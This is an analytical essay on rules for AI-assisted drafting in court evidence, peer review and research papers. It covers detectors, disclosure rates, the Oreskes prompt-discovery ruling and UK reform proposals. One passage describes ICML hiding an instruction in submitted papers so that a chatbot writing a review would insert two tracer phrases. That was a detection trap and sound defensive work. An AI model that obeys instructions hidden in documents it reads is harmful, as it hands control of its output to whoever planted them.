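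The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, took a narrower approach. For applications due from 25 September 2025, it does not consider a proposal the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it. Applicants may still use AI for limited help. If NIH discovers a breach after awarding a grant, it may refer the case for a misconduct inquiry and suspend or end the funding. NIH introduced the rule partly because of the volume of applications. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the same notice limits how many a person may submit.

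NIH's rule rightly focuses on who came up with the idea, because that is what a funder pays for. But the agency also promised to use software that detects AI-generated text, which can only examine wording. The software would miss a researcher who asks a model to devise a project and then describes it in his own words, and it might flag one who had the idea herself but asked a model to polish every paragraph.

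The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a ban on AI in peer review in 2026. One of its two policies banned AI altogether, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers could say which policy they preferred. The organisers then hid an instruction in each submitted paper to include two particular phrases in the review. A person would not see the instruction, but a chatbot would read it. The phrases came from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by coincidence.

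In March 2026 the organisers reported that they had caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Many reviewers had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers because of these breaches. The trap caught only reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole paper and copied out its answer, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

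In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research banned peer reviewers for its journals from using AI. *Nature* reported in 2025 that when the association later ran past reviews through a detector, the share with AI-generated text had fallen by half after the ban. The share then more than doubled within months and kept rising. Chatbot use was growing everywhere during that period, so the share might have risen even faster without the ban, but the ban clearly did not hold use down for long.

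### The case for a ban

The best argument for banning AI from witness statements is that people are poor judges of how it changes their words. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment tended to approve drafts that overstated their opinions. Unlike Clause 12, a rule that tells the operator to use AI but make sure it does not change her meaning relies on a skill that most people seem to lack.

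A ban that requires signers to declare they did not use AI also makes it easier to hold them answerable. An expert can honestly believe a false sentence that a chatbot wrote about a valve, but is much less likely to be honestly mistaken about having used a chatbot. Neilson reports that a New South Wales lawyer who breaks the rule could be in contempt of court, and that the court will throw out the material.

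The ban also has little downside for a witness of fact. The operator needs no expertise to describe what she saw, and the court doesn't need better prose than her own. The downside is much greater for research papers, because readers want a clear account of the experiment and rarely care which author chose the words.

### Can anyone detect a breach?

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven other detectors on 91 essays written by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

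The best detectors have improved a great deal. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared several commercial ones. The strongest, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than one human passage in 200 and caught nearly all the AI-generated ones. Even at that rate, a court system that screened 10,000 honest statements could wrongly suspect up to 50 witnesses of lying about AI.

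Even a perfectly accurate detector would not reliably identify violations of the New South Wales rule. The note permits AI translation and bans AI rewording, but a language model may have chosen every word in both cases. The detector would correctly flag a permitted translation as machine-written. It also could not show whether an expert's reasoning was her own before a model put it into sentences.

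ICML avoided these problems because it controlled the document that a dishonest reviewer would feed to the chatbot. A court does not control an operator's memory or an engineer's notes, but it has cross-examination, which ICML did not. A lawyer can ask any witness whether she used AI, and she must answer under oath. Several US experts have admitted to it when asked. The objection that AI use is hard to detect is therefore weaker for courts. A witness who breaks the rule has to lie and may have to repeat the lie under questioning, which people who would ignore a journal's policy may be more reluctant to do. However, most cases settle before anyone asks the witness about AI use.

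### AI in ordinary software

Word processors, e-mail programs and search engines now include generative AI, so a signer may use it without meaning to. The practice note tries to deal with this by exempting functions instead of products. It names Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as generative AI, but its restrictions don't apply to a witness who uses AI only to correct her spelling.

This is a sensible solution, but many tools combine exempt and banned features. A grammar checker may offer to fix a verb and, in the same menu, to make the sentence clearer. The witness may accept the first suggestion, but accepting the second breaks clause 12. The exemption for search engines covers only those that don't give "an apparently personalised textual answer", and Google now often puts an AI-written answer above its list of websites. A witness could therefore sign a false declaration through carelessness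 rather than dishonesty. Courts could reduce the problem by naming the common features that witnesses must turn off.

### People who need help with words

A ban takes help away from people who write in a second language or have a disability. The New South Wales exemptions partly address this objection. McCullough Robertson's *Gen AI practice notes amended following consultation with legal profession* (2025) reports that translation was added to the exempt functions only after lawyers commented. A witness can now give her account in Vietnamese and have software translate it, and someone who cannot type can dictate.

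These exemptions produce some strange results. A witness who speaks no English may let a model choose every English word in her statement, but a witness who speaks imperfect English may not let it improve her wording. Translation can change how certain a witness sounds as easily as rewording can. A person whose disability makes it hard to organise an account may need help beyond transcription, which the note allows only from a human. A power to grant exceptions in such cases would place little burden on the court.

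Clumsy English does most witnesses of fact no harm, because judges want to know what they saw, but researchers have more to lose from it. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in 2023 and found that those with little English could need about 50% longer than native speakers to write a paper. Non-native speakers were also about two and a half times as likely to report that a journal had rejected their work because of its English. A ban on AI rewording would leave those authors to accept the disadvantage or pay a human editor, who can also distort a claim.

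Bans also take help away from people who can't afford a lawyer. A litigant without one may not use a chatbot to draft her statement, even though a company's manager can have a solicitor draft his. In *The Legal Profession in Transition*, a speech to legal aid lawyers, Bell (2026) responds to the general claim that AI will make justice more equal. He argues that large firms buy or build specialised systems, while legal aid offices and the public rely on ordinary chatbots. He also finds that many litigants who use AI to argue their own cases don't understand what it has written. He hopes that AustLII, a free legal database, will build a good public tool.

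He is probably right that access to AI is unequal, although he concedes that researchers have struggled to show that the specialised systems are more accurate. He also mentions a computer-science lecturer who used AI agents to win an employment case against lawyers. Unequal access to the best AI is a weak reason to stop people using the AI they have. A better defence of the ban on AI-written statements is that a litigant's account of what happened should be her own, even if she can't afford help with it. That defence would be more convincing if her opponent's statement also had to be in his own words.

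### Lawyers may still reword evidence

Lawyers in New South Wales have long shaped witness statements, and the practice note does not stop them. Bell said he was "not naïve" about this. In his view, a lawyer may listen to a witness and faithfully write down her evidence but may not improperly reformulate it. He thinks AI should not be allowed to do what a lawyer may not.

This reply justifies only part of the rule. The note bans AI from both improper reformulation and the faithful drafting that Bell allows a lawyer to do. To justify the difference, one has to argue that a lawyer is the safer drafter. A lawyer can ask the operator what she meant by "stiff" and notice when she hesitates, and a court can discipline a lawyer who invents an answer. A model could ask her questions too, but it might distort her answers even if told not to. However, the lawyer works for one side and knows which answer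 would help it.

The comparison therefore supports tighter rules for lawyers at least as well as it supports looser ones for AI. Western Australia has already gone further, with its court going back to hearing witnesses in civil cases give their evidence aloud. Bell quotes the state's Chief Justice, Peter Quinlan, as explaining that judges there had come to doubt whether written statements reflected witnesses' own words.

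## Does disclosure of AI drafting work?

Disclosure rules allow AI drafting if signers state that they used it and how. Most journals with a policy on AI take this approach, and some US judges require disclosure in court filings. So far it has worked badly. By the end of 2025 most biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing, but very few authors mentioned it, and experiments suggest that people trust authors less when they disclose it. A record of the signer's prompts and the model's output, if one was kept, is much more useful than a one-line statement.

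Disclosure is supposed to help readers decide how far to trust a text, let opponents and reviewers test the parts that came from a model, and discourage careless use of AI by making signers admit they used it. It can do these things only if signers disclose.

### How much research text is AI-assisted?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words such as "delves" and "potential" became much more common in biomedical abstracts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and three colleagues used this change to estimate that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

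That figure was a minimum, and probably far below the true one. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) explain why in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They started with 379 words that became unusually common in 2024 and could appear in a paper on any topic. For each word, they extended the 2018 to 2022 trend in the share of papers containing it to predict what the share would have been in later years without AI. They then compared the prediction with the actual share.

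One of the words is "these". The trend predicted that it would appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The gap suggests that AI helped with at least 17% of abstracts. But some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap leaves them out. A simple equation corrects for this:

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*

Here *q* is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, and *β* is the share written with AI help. The word appears in a share *h* of the abstracts written without AI and *m* of those written with it, so *q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*. Rearranging gives *β* = (*q* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*). Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). For "these", this minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

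Using many words at once brings the minimum closer to the true figure. If the set is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so *m* is close to 1. Applied to 1.2 million open-access papers, this method gave the following estimates:

| | Abstracts with AI help | Full papers with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

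Full papers score higher because they give authors more places to use AI. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues also looked at 255-word passages. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% of those from methods sections. Authors seem to use AI most where they interpret their results.

Researchers can also make such estimates by generating the AI text themselves. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the word frequencies of abstracts from before 2023 with those of GPT-3.5 rewrites, which gave a pattern to look for in newer abstracts. But the results depend on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer-science abstracts that estimated AI use at 18% and 35%. Estimates for all fields in 2024 also vary, from 7% to 16% in the studies collected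 in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025).

The 89% could be wrong too, because it is based on the assumption that human vocabulary would have kept to its old trend. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. If people writing without AI had come to use "these" in 40% of abstracts, the minimum for that word would fall from 25% to 17%. Other authors deliberately avoid words that look like AI, which lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the right answer to within two percentage points in simulated data, but no simulation can show how people would have written if ChatGPT had never existed. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley is more reassuring, because over 70% of the researchers surveyed said they used AI for help with writing.

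The figure also doesn't measure how much help each author had. A paper counts whether a model polished one paragraph or wrote the whole discussion, so the figure does not show that AI writes 89% of biomedical papers.

### How many authors say so?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked at the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

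He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about one in a thousand. The rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. At the 0.43% rate, that implies that about 17% of papers used AI. If the true share was closer to the 52% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for full biomedical papers in 2024, the ratio was more than 100 to 1, although the two samples cover different fields.

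Not all of these authors broke a rule. Some journals, including those of Springer Nature, don't ask authors to declare simple AI copy-editing, and He and Bu could not tell polishing from drafting. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for them in a separate section or in the cover letter. Many of the papers may also predate their journal's policy. Still, two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure came from journals with an AI policy, and roughly the same share of journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies prompted authors to disclose.

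Publishers' own figures are higher but still low. The BMJ Group asks authors about AI use at submission. Authors disclosed it in just under 6% of some 25,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals in 2024. The American Association for Cancer Research also requires disclosure at submission. Its detector found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, and *Nature* reported that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI.

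The BMJ figure suggests that a direct question works better than a paragraph in the instructions. An author can overlook the instructions or decide that they don't apply to minor polishing, but would have to answer the question falsely to hide AI use. Even so, the disclosure rate is far below any plausible estimate of AI use.

### Why would a signer keep quiet?

Disclosing the use of AI reduces trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone doing a job, and some learned that the person had used AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less if he disclosed using AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if it disclosed using AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed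 using AI.

The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and changing the wording did not remove it. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust was lowest when a third party exposed the AI use.

These judgments were mostly about hypothetical people, and none concerned an expert witness. Readers who already suspect that everyone uses AI may also react less strongly. But if the result holds for signers, readers will have less trust in an author who admits to using AI than in one who used it just as much and hid it.

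Suppose a signer loses *c* by disclosing AI drafting and *L* if someone catches her concealing it, which happens with probability *p*. Her average loss from concealment is *pL*, so she gains by concealing whenever *pL* is less than *c*. If *c* is 10 and *L* is 100, she gains if the chance of detection is below 10%.

| Loss from disclosing (*c*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Concealment pays unless detection exceeds |
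|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 25 | 40% |
| 40 | 100 | 40% |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate an author's incentives. She has little to lose by admitting that a model fixed her grammar, so even a small risk of being caught should make her disclose it. She could lose a great deal by admitting that the model supplied the argument. If she responds to these incentives, she will disclose the grammar help, which readers care about least, and hide the help with the argument, which matters most.

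Careful signers also have less reason to fear detection. In 2024 the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", and later retracted it. An author who had deleted that line would probably have escaped notice, since few editors would punish someone based only on an AI detector's result.

An expert witness risks more than an author by lying about AI use, because lying under cross-examination can cost the client the case and the expert any future work. A disclosure rule should therefore get more honest answers in court than in a journal. This reasoning doesn't account for people who disclose because they think it right, whatever the risk, and who bear the penalty for disclosing.

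That penalty is also likely to affect some researchers more than others. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 researchers used AI to help with 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking ones. If every AI user disclosed, researchers who needed help with their English would lose trust about twice as often as those who didn't.

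### What would readers learn if more authors disclosed?

When most authors use AI, readers can learn almost nothing from a missing disclosure statement. Suppose 89% of papers are AI-assisted and half of the authors who used AI disclose it. About 80% of the papers without a statement would then be AI-assisted too. If nine in ten of those authors disclosed, the figure would still be 45%. A journal would need almost complete compliance before readers could take a missing statement to mean that the authors wrote the paper themselves.

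A statement that the authors used AI is not much more informative, because most authors use it. It is also a poor reason to trust a paper less, since a researcher who had a model rewrite each paragraph and then checked every sentence against the data may deserve more trust than one who wrote the paper alone in a hurry.

Disclosure might even make signers less careful. The evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment on conflicts of interest by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely told them what to guess. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

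Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little, and made bigger mistakes than estimators who didn't know. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

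The first reason hardly applies to AI drafting, since an author gains nothing from a model's mistakes. The second might, because an author who has written "we used ChatGPT" could feel that checking is now partly the reader's job. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who sign AI drafts, so the worry rests only on analogy. Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Using AI is usually a choice too, so a disclosure rule might persuade some signers to do without it, though it would deter careful users as well as careless ones.

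### What can a short statement tell anyone?

*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026), a survey of the top 100 neurology journals, found that 96 require disclosure. The paper's own disclosure is a good example. The researchers say they used ChatGPT "solely to assist with grammar and wording refinement", not for data extraction, analysis, interpretation or content generation, and that they reviewed every edit for accuracy.

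This statement is better than most because it rules out any help more serious than rewording, the second level on the scale of drafting help. But a reader can't check this. Like the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, these researchers could be honest and still have missed a change of meaning. To find one, a reader would need the paragraph as it was before ChatGPT edited it, and ICMJE's guidance does not ask authors for that version.

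Disclosure of process would include the prompts, the model's answers, and the text before and after the model's help. A sceptic could then see whether the author asked for a smoother sentence or for a reason to believe the conclusion. But such a record is laborious to produce and to read. Few peer reviewers would go through 350 pages of chat logs for a paper on migraine, though opposing lawyers will because their client pays them to.

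### The Oreskes prompts

Lawyers have fought hardest over this kind of record in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* (previously *v. Shell Oil*). The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued several Shell companies in Connecticut federal court in 2021 over a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront. CLF says the companies failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms, so a flood could wash oil and chemicals into nearby neighbourhoods. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to give an opinion on what Shell knew about these risks.

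Oreskes's research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to find the relevant papers among the documents that Shell had handed over, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). He ran the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, on a server that CLF says it rented for this case alone. Oreskes read every document the models selected. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" and that it had generated nothing in her report.

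AI therefore affected what this report was based on, but not how it was worded. This is closest to the fourth level of drafting help, in which a model supplies sources, though these were genuine Shell documents that Oreskes had read.

Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the expert's report, served in May 2025, disclosed the use of AI and listed some search terms with their frequencies. Shell also wanted the prompts and the model's outputs. In August, CLF replied that "no experimental prompts were stored". In December, Shell asked the court to step in. Kaurov confirmed in a declaration that he had used prompts and outputs interactively to find documents and had not kept a complete log.

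On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* quotes his answers to CLF's main arguments:

- CLF argued that an expert's prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and that the way Oreskes had narrowed down the documents was part of hers.
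- The two sides had agreed not to demand each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications", and CLF said that prompts were notes. Farrish replied that such an agreement had to be "quite clear" to block discovery, and this one was not.
- CLF said Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over. Farrish pointed out that Kaurov's own declaration mentioned prompts.

The last argument matters because keyword searches and language models work differently. An ordinary keyword search for "sea level rise" finds documents containing those words. A language model needs an instruction, such as "list the documents that discuss sea-level rise", and has to interpret what counts as discussing it. Minerva26 points out that a list of keywords leaves out both the instruction and any changes Kaurov made to it after seeing the first results.

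Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any surviving prompts or to state in a signed response, after a "diligent search", that it had nothing more. CLF could face sanctions if that statement turned out to be false. Farrish made no finding that any prompts had survived.

CLF objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold in June while he considered the matter. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF complained it would have to disclose material that did not exist. CLF also argued that Shell had never formally requested the prompts and had asked for them only in e-mails and letters. Shell answered in a brief that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay*, 2026).

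In November 2026 Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections and gave it until 18 December to comply. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he also added a new reason. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to state the basis for each opinion, and he held that prompts used to choose the expert's documents are part of that basis. This goes further than Farrish did, because an expert has to disclose the basis with the report, while an opponent has to know to ask for prompts that are merely open to discovery.

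Shell had good reason to want the prompts. Oreskes's own reading was a safeguard against irrelevant documents that the model had selected by mistake, but it could not show her what the model had left out. If an instruction had asked only for documents in which Shell's staff admitted a danger, a memo concluding that the terminal was safe might never have reached her. Shell had all the documents and could find that memo itself, but only the prompts would show whether she had missed it by bad luck or because of how her team had framed the search.

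The ruling doesn't settle whether prompts used for writing are protected. Rule 26 protects drafts, and a request to smooth out a paragraph looks much like part of a draft. A request for reasons is different, because the report must state the reasons for an opinion anyway. On Oliver's logic, the Watson Grinding expert's request for reasons why 3M was not at fault would seem to be part of the basis for his opinion, though other judges are free to disagree. The May order also left open whether lawyers' own prompts are protected, as The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) points out.

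Mayer Brown worries that disclosure would be burdensome if courts required it. People often use AI by trial and error, and opponents could demand every abandoned attempt, including those that had no influence on the opinion. The concern is fair, though handing over a saved log takes much less effort than reconstructing one that nobody kept.

No order can solve this problem for CLF. In June Minerva26 suggested that CLF would have to ask Microsoft, which may store prompts for a time to check for abuse. If Microsoft has nothing either, the dispute could shift to whether CLF should have preserved the records. Oreskes disclosed her use of AI, and her side has spent over a year arguing about it, while an expert who said nothing might never have faced the question. If the court also imposes no penalty for missing logs, other experts will have good reason to disclose little about their use of AI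 and keep no records.

### US court orders on AI in filings

American judges began to demand disclosure in 2023, after two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, was the first. He required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against traditional legal sources. Since lawyers filed the certificate at the start of a case, the judge could not use it to identify which later passages came from a model. Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade went further, requiring lawyers in his court to name the program and identify the specific text it had drafted.

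Other courts decided against requiring disclosure. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a certificate much like Starr's in late 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after lawyers mostly criticised it. In June 2026 Florida's Supreme Court replaced differing local disclosure orders with a single rule that does not mention AI use. According to Minerva26, anyone who signs a filing there now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can punish signers who get this wrong.

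These rules were written for lawyers' briefs and fit expert reports poorly. Minerva26 advises Florida lawyers to also check the sources their experts cite. This is prudent, but the rule text it quotes covers only legal authorities, and the articles GPT-4o invented for Hancock in *Kohls v. Ellison* were scientific. Connecticut's state courts have adopted a broader rule. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify evidence produced by AI, along with citations and legal authorities.

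Florida's choice makes sense for briefs, because a judge can look up every case a brief cites without knowing how the lawyer found it. An expert's opinion is harder to check from the page, because the judge also has to know how the expert reached it, and a rule about accurate citations does not require the expert to explain that.

### Police reports in California

California has gone furthest in combining a statement with a record. Its law SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports written wholly or partly by AI. Some officers now produce these with software such as Axon's Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft report.

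Under SB 524, police departments must require four things:

- The report states that AI wrote all or part of it and identifies the program.
- The officer signs to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The department keeps the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The department keeps a record of who used the AI and of any video or audio it worked from.

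The signature alone would add little, because an officer who skims a fluent draft can sincerely confirm that it is true. The first draft makes the signature testable. Suppose the software writes that a driver "refused" to get out of his car, but on the recording the driver says nothing. A defence lawyer who has the recording, the draft and the final report can see that the word came from the software and that the officer left it in, and can ask the officer whether he remembers a refusal.

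Software companies may not keep AI-generated first drafts unless the law requires it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save them. It quoted an Axon manager saying this was "by design", to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches".

SB 524 also changes the incentives for an officer who would prefer not to disclose AI use. The department buys the software and can see who used it, so an officer who left out the statement would run a high risk of being caught. Because every AI-assisted report carries the same statement, including it doesn't reflect badly on any one officer. Neither is true of a researcher with a private ChatGPT account or an expert working from home. Nor does the department's access to the software help when an officer pastes his notes into a chatbot on his own phone instead. The law still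 requires him to disclose this, but the department would have no first draft to keep.

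## Should witnesses of fact and experts face different rules?

There is a good case for different rules, at least when a witness of fact testifies from memory. Nobody else can inspect a memory, and rewording can distort it. An expert offers reasoning, which opponents can test if they know how the expert arrived at it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended such rules in October 2026. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not shaped the substance of their statements. Experts would disclose how they had used AI, and lawyers would only need to name the person responsible for their own documents. The distinction works less well for experts who report what they saw themselves, and honest witnesses may struggle to say whether AI "influenced" them.

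### The witness's own words

English civil courts wanted witnesses to use their own words long before chatbots existed. Practice Direction 32, which applies in most civil cases, requires them to do so wherever practicable. Practice Direction 57AC adds stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear many of the larger commercial disputes. A lawyer who helps prepare such a statement must sign a certificate of compliance and should avoid leading questions. The lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting", but the content must come from a record or notes of what the witness said. According to Dechert, those preparing a statement should also avoid, as far as possible, any practice that might alter the witness's recollection.

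A solicitor may therefore interview the valve operator and write up her account. If the operator says the wheel felt stiff, the solicitor should not write that it had seized, or ask her, "Had it seized?"

Neither direction mentions AI. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, quotes the White Book, the standard commentary on the court rules. Its editors think the emphasis on a witness's own words "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI" in drafting statements.

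### What the Council proposed

The Civil Justice Council agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group was originally meant to look only at lawyers' use of AI, but it asked to cover experts' use too. Its remit still excluded people without lawyers.

In its interim report of 17 February 2026, the group proposed that trial witness statements include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Most of those words also appear in the New South Wales ban. Transcription and corrections to spelling or grammar would not count as generating content. Experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond such administrative help and name the tools.

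For documents that lawyers prepare, such as claims, defences and written arguments, the group proposed requiring only that lawyers take responsibility for the content. It reasoned that lawyers answer to professional regulators, and that AI was becoming so common in legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it. One English firm, Garfield Law, already uses an AI platform to produce simple claim documents, with named solicitors accountable for the work.

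This is sensible for legal arguments, which judges can check. It is less obviously right for a claim or a defence, because these also contain allegations of fact, and the client may sign a statement of truth confirming them. A client could then vouch for a model's version of events under a rule that requires only a lawyer's name.

The group published an update on 30 June (Reed Smith, *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*). Most respondents agreed about lawyers' documents but were divided over witness statements. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) quotes concerns that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" without anyone noticing. The group replied that many of these problems also arise without AI, and it was still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination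 might be enough to deal with them.

By its final report of 29 October, the Civil Justice Council had decided that witnesses of fact needed a declaration after all. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026).

| Signer | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Witness of fact, at trial | Declaration that AI did not generate or rephrase the content | Declaration that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
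| Expert | Account of any AI use beyond administrative help, naming the tools | Declaration if AI generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test the evidence |
| Lawyer, for claims, defences and arguments | A responsible name | A responsible name |

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that, under the revised wording, witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. The earlier version had explicitly covered rephrasing. The group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI, whichever tool the witness used.

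The person making the declaration also seems to have changed. For trial statements outside the Business and Property Courts, the interim report proposed that the lawyer make it. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes the final version as a declaration by the witness. The promise would then come from the person giving the evidence, but, as in New South Wales, that person may not know what software the solicitor used.

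The group decided not to require anyone to ask the court's permission to use AI. It also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use.

The recommendations are not yet binding. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, would first have to draft a new practice direction and amend the existing rules. As of early December 2026, five weeks after the report, it does not appear to have adopted any of the recommendations.

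### The argument for different rules

The group gave its reasons briefly. It wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words, and it wanted opponents to be able to test what experts say. Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. When a witness of fact testifies from memory, the court has to judge what she remembers and how well.
2. Her choice of words is part of the evidence for this.
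3. AI drafting can change her words, and possibly her memory, without her noticing.
4. Questioning her later cannot reliably recover the original account.
5. An expert's opinion is only as good as the data and reasoning behind it.
6. Opponents can test these, whoever worded the report, if they know how the expert reached the opinion.

If all six are true, courts should keep AI out of a witness's account but can let an expert use it openly.

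The first two premises fit the valve operator well. If she says "I think it was stiffer than the day before", the judge can learn something about her memory from the words "I think". The wording matters much less when a manager's statement mostly repeats his company's e-mails, since the judge can read those. The interim report partly allowed for this, suggesting that it might be unobjectionable to have AI summarise background facts or the history of a case in statements not meant for trial.

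On the third premise, the evidence that AI changes people's wording is stronger than the evidence that AI drafts change their memories, because the memory experiments used chatbots that questioned witnesses rather than drafting their statements. English judges have long had the same worry about human coaching. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned that even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of an account towards a version that seems more accurate. The court prohibited training witnesses in criminal cases because afterwards "the evidence may no longer be their own".

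The fifth and sixth premises are right about the valve engineer's opinion, because the manufacturer's expert can examine the same broken stem. They are weaker where an expert's opinion rests on a model's reasoning that the expert can't assess. Disclosure would reveal that problem but not solve it. The sixth premise also depends on experts disclosing what they did.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The Court of Appeal considered a version of it in June 2026.

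### A complainant who rehearsed with AI

*R v FGD* (Court of Appeal, 2026) arose from a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. After being challenged in cross-examination about their movements on the night, the complainant went home and collected screenshots to show where they had been. The defence asked to see everything on the complainant's phone, and the trial judge ordered a full download.

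It turned up two documents. They contained a summary of what the complainant remembered, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The summary was meant to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant explained, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". (The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal judges proceeded on that basis.)

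The trial judge decided that this was coaching and stopped the case. The defence had persuaded him that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from someone else's.

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and sent the case for retrial. Lady Justice May pointed out that the complainant's main evidence was a police interview, apparently recorded years before the complainant turned to AI, and that there were also text messages to friends from the time. The AI might have affected only the answers in cross-examination, which the jury could compare with the AI documents. She added that human coaching usually happens in private, whereas here the jury could read everything the AI had suggested.

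That last reason is slightly too optimistic. The judges did not know what the complainant had typed, so the jury might see the suggested answers without knowing which parts had come from the complainant. But the main reason is convincing, and it limits the fourth premise, because a court can cope with AI's influence on a witness if it has an account from before the AI was involved.

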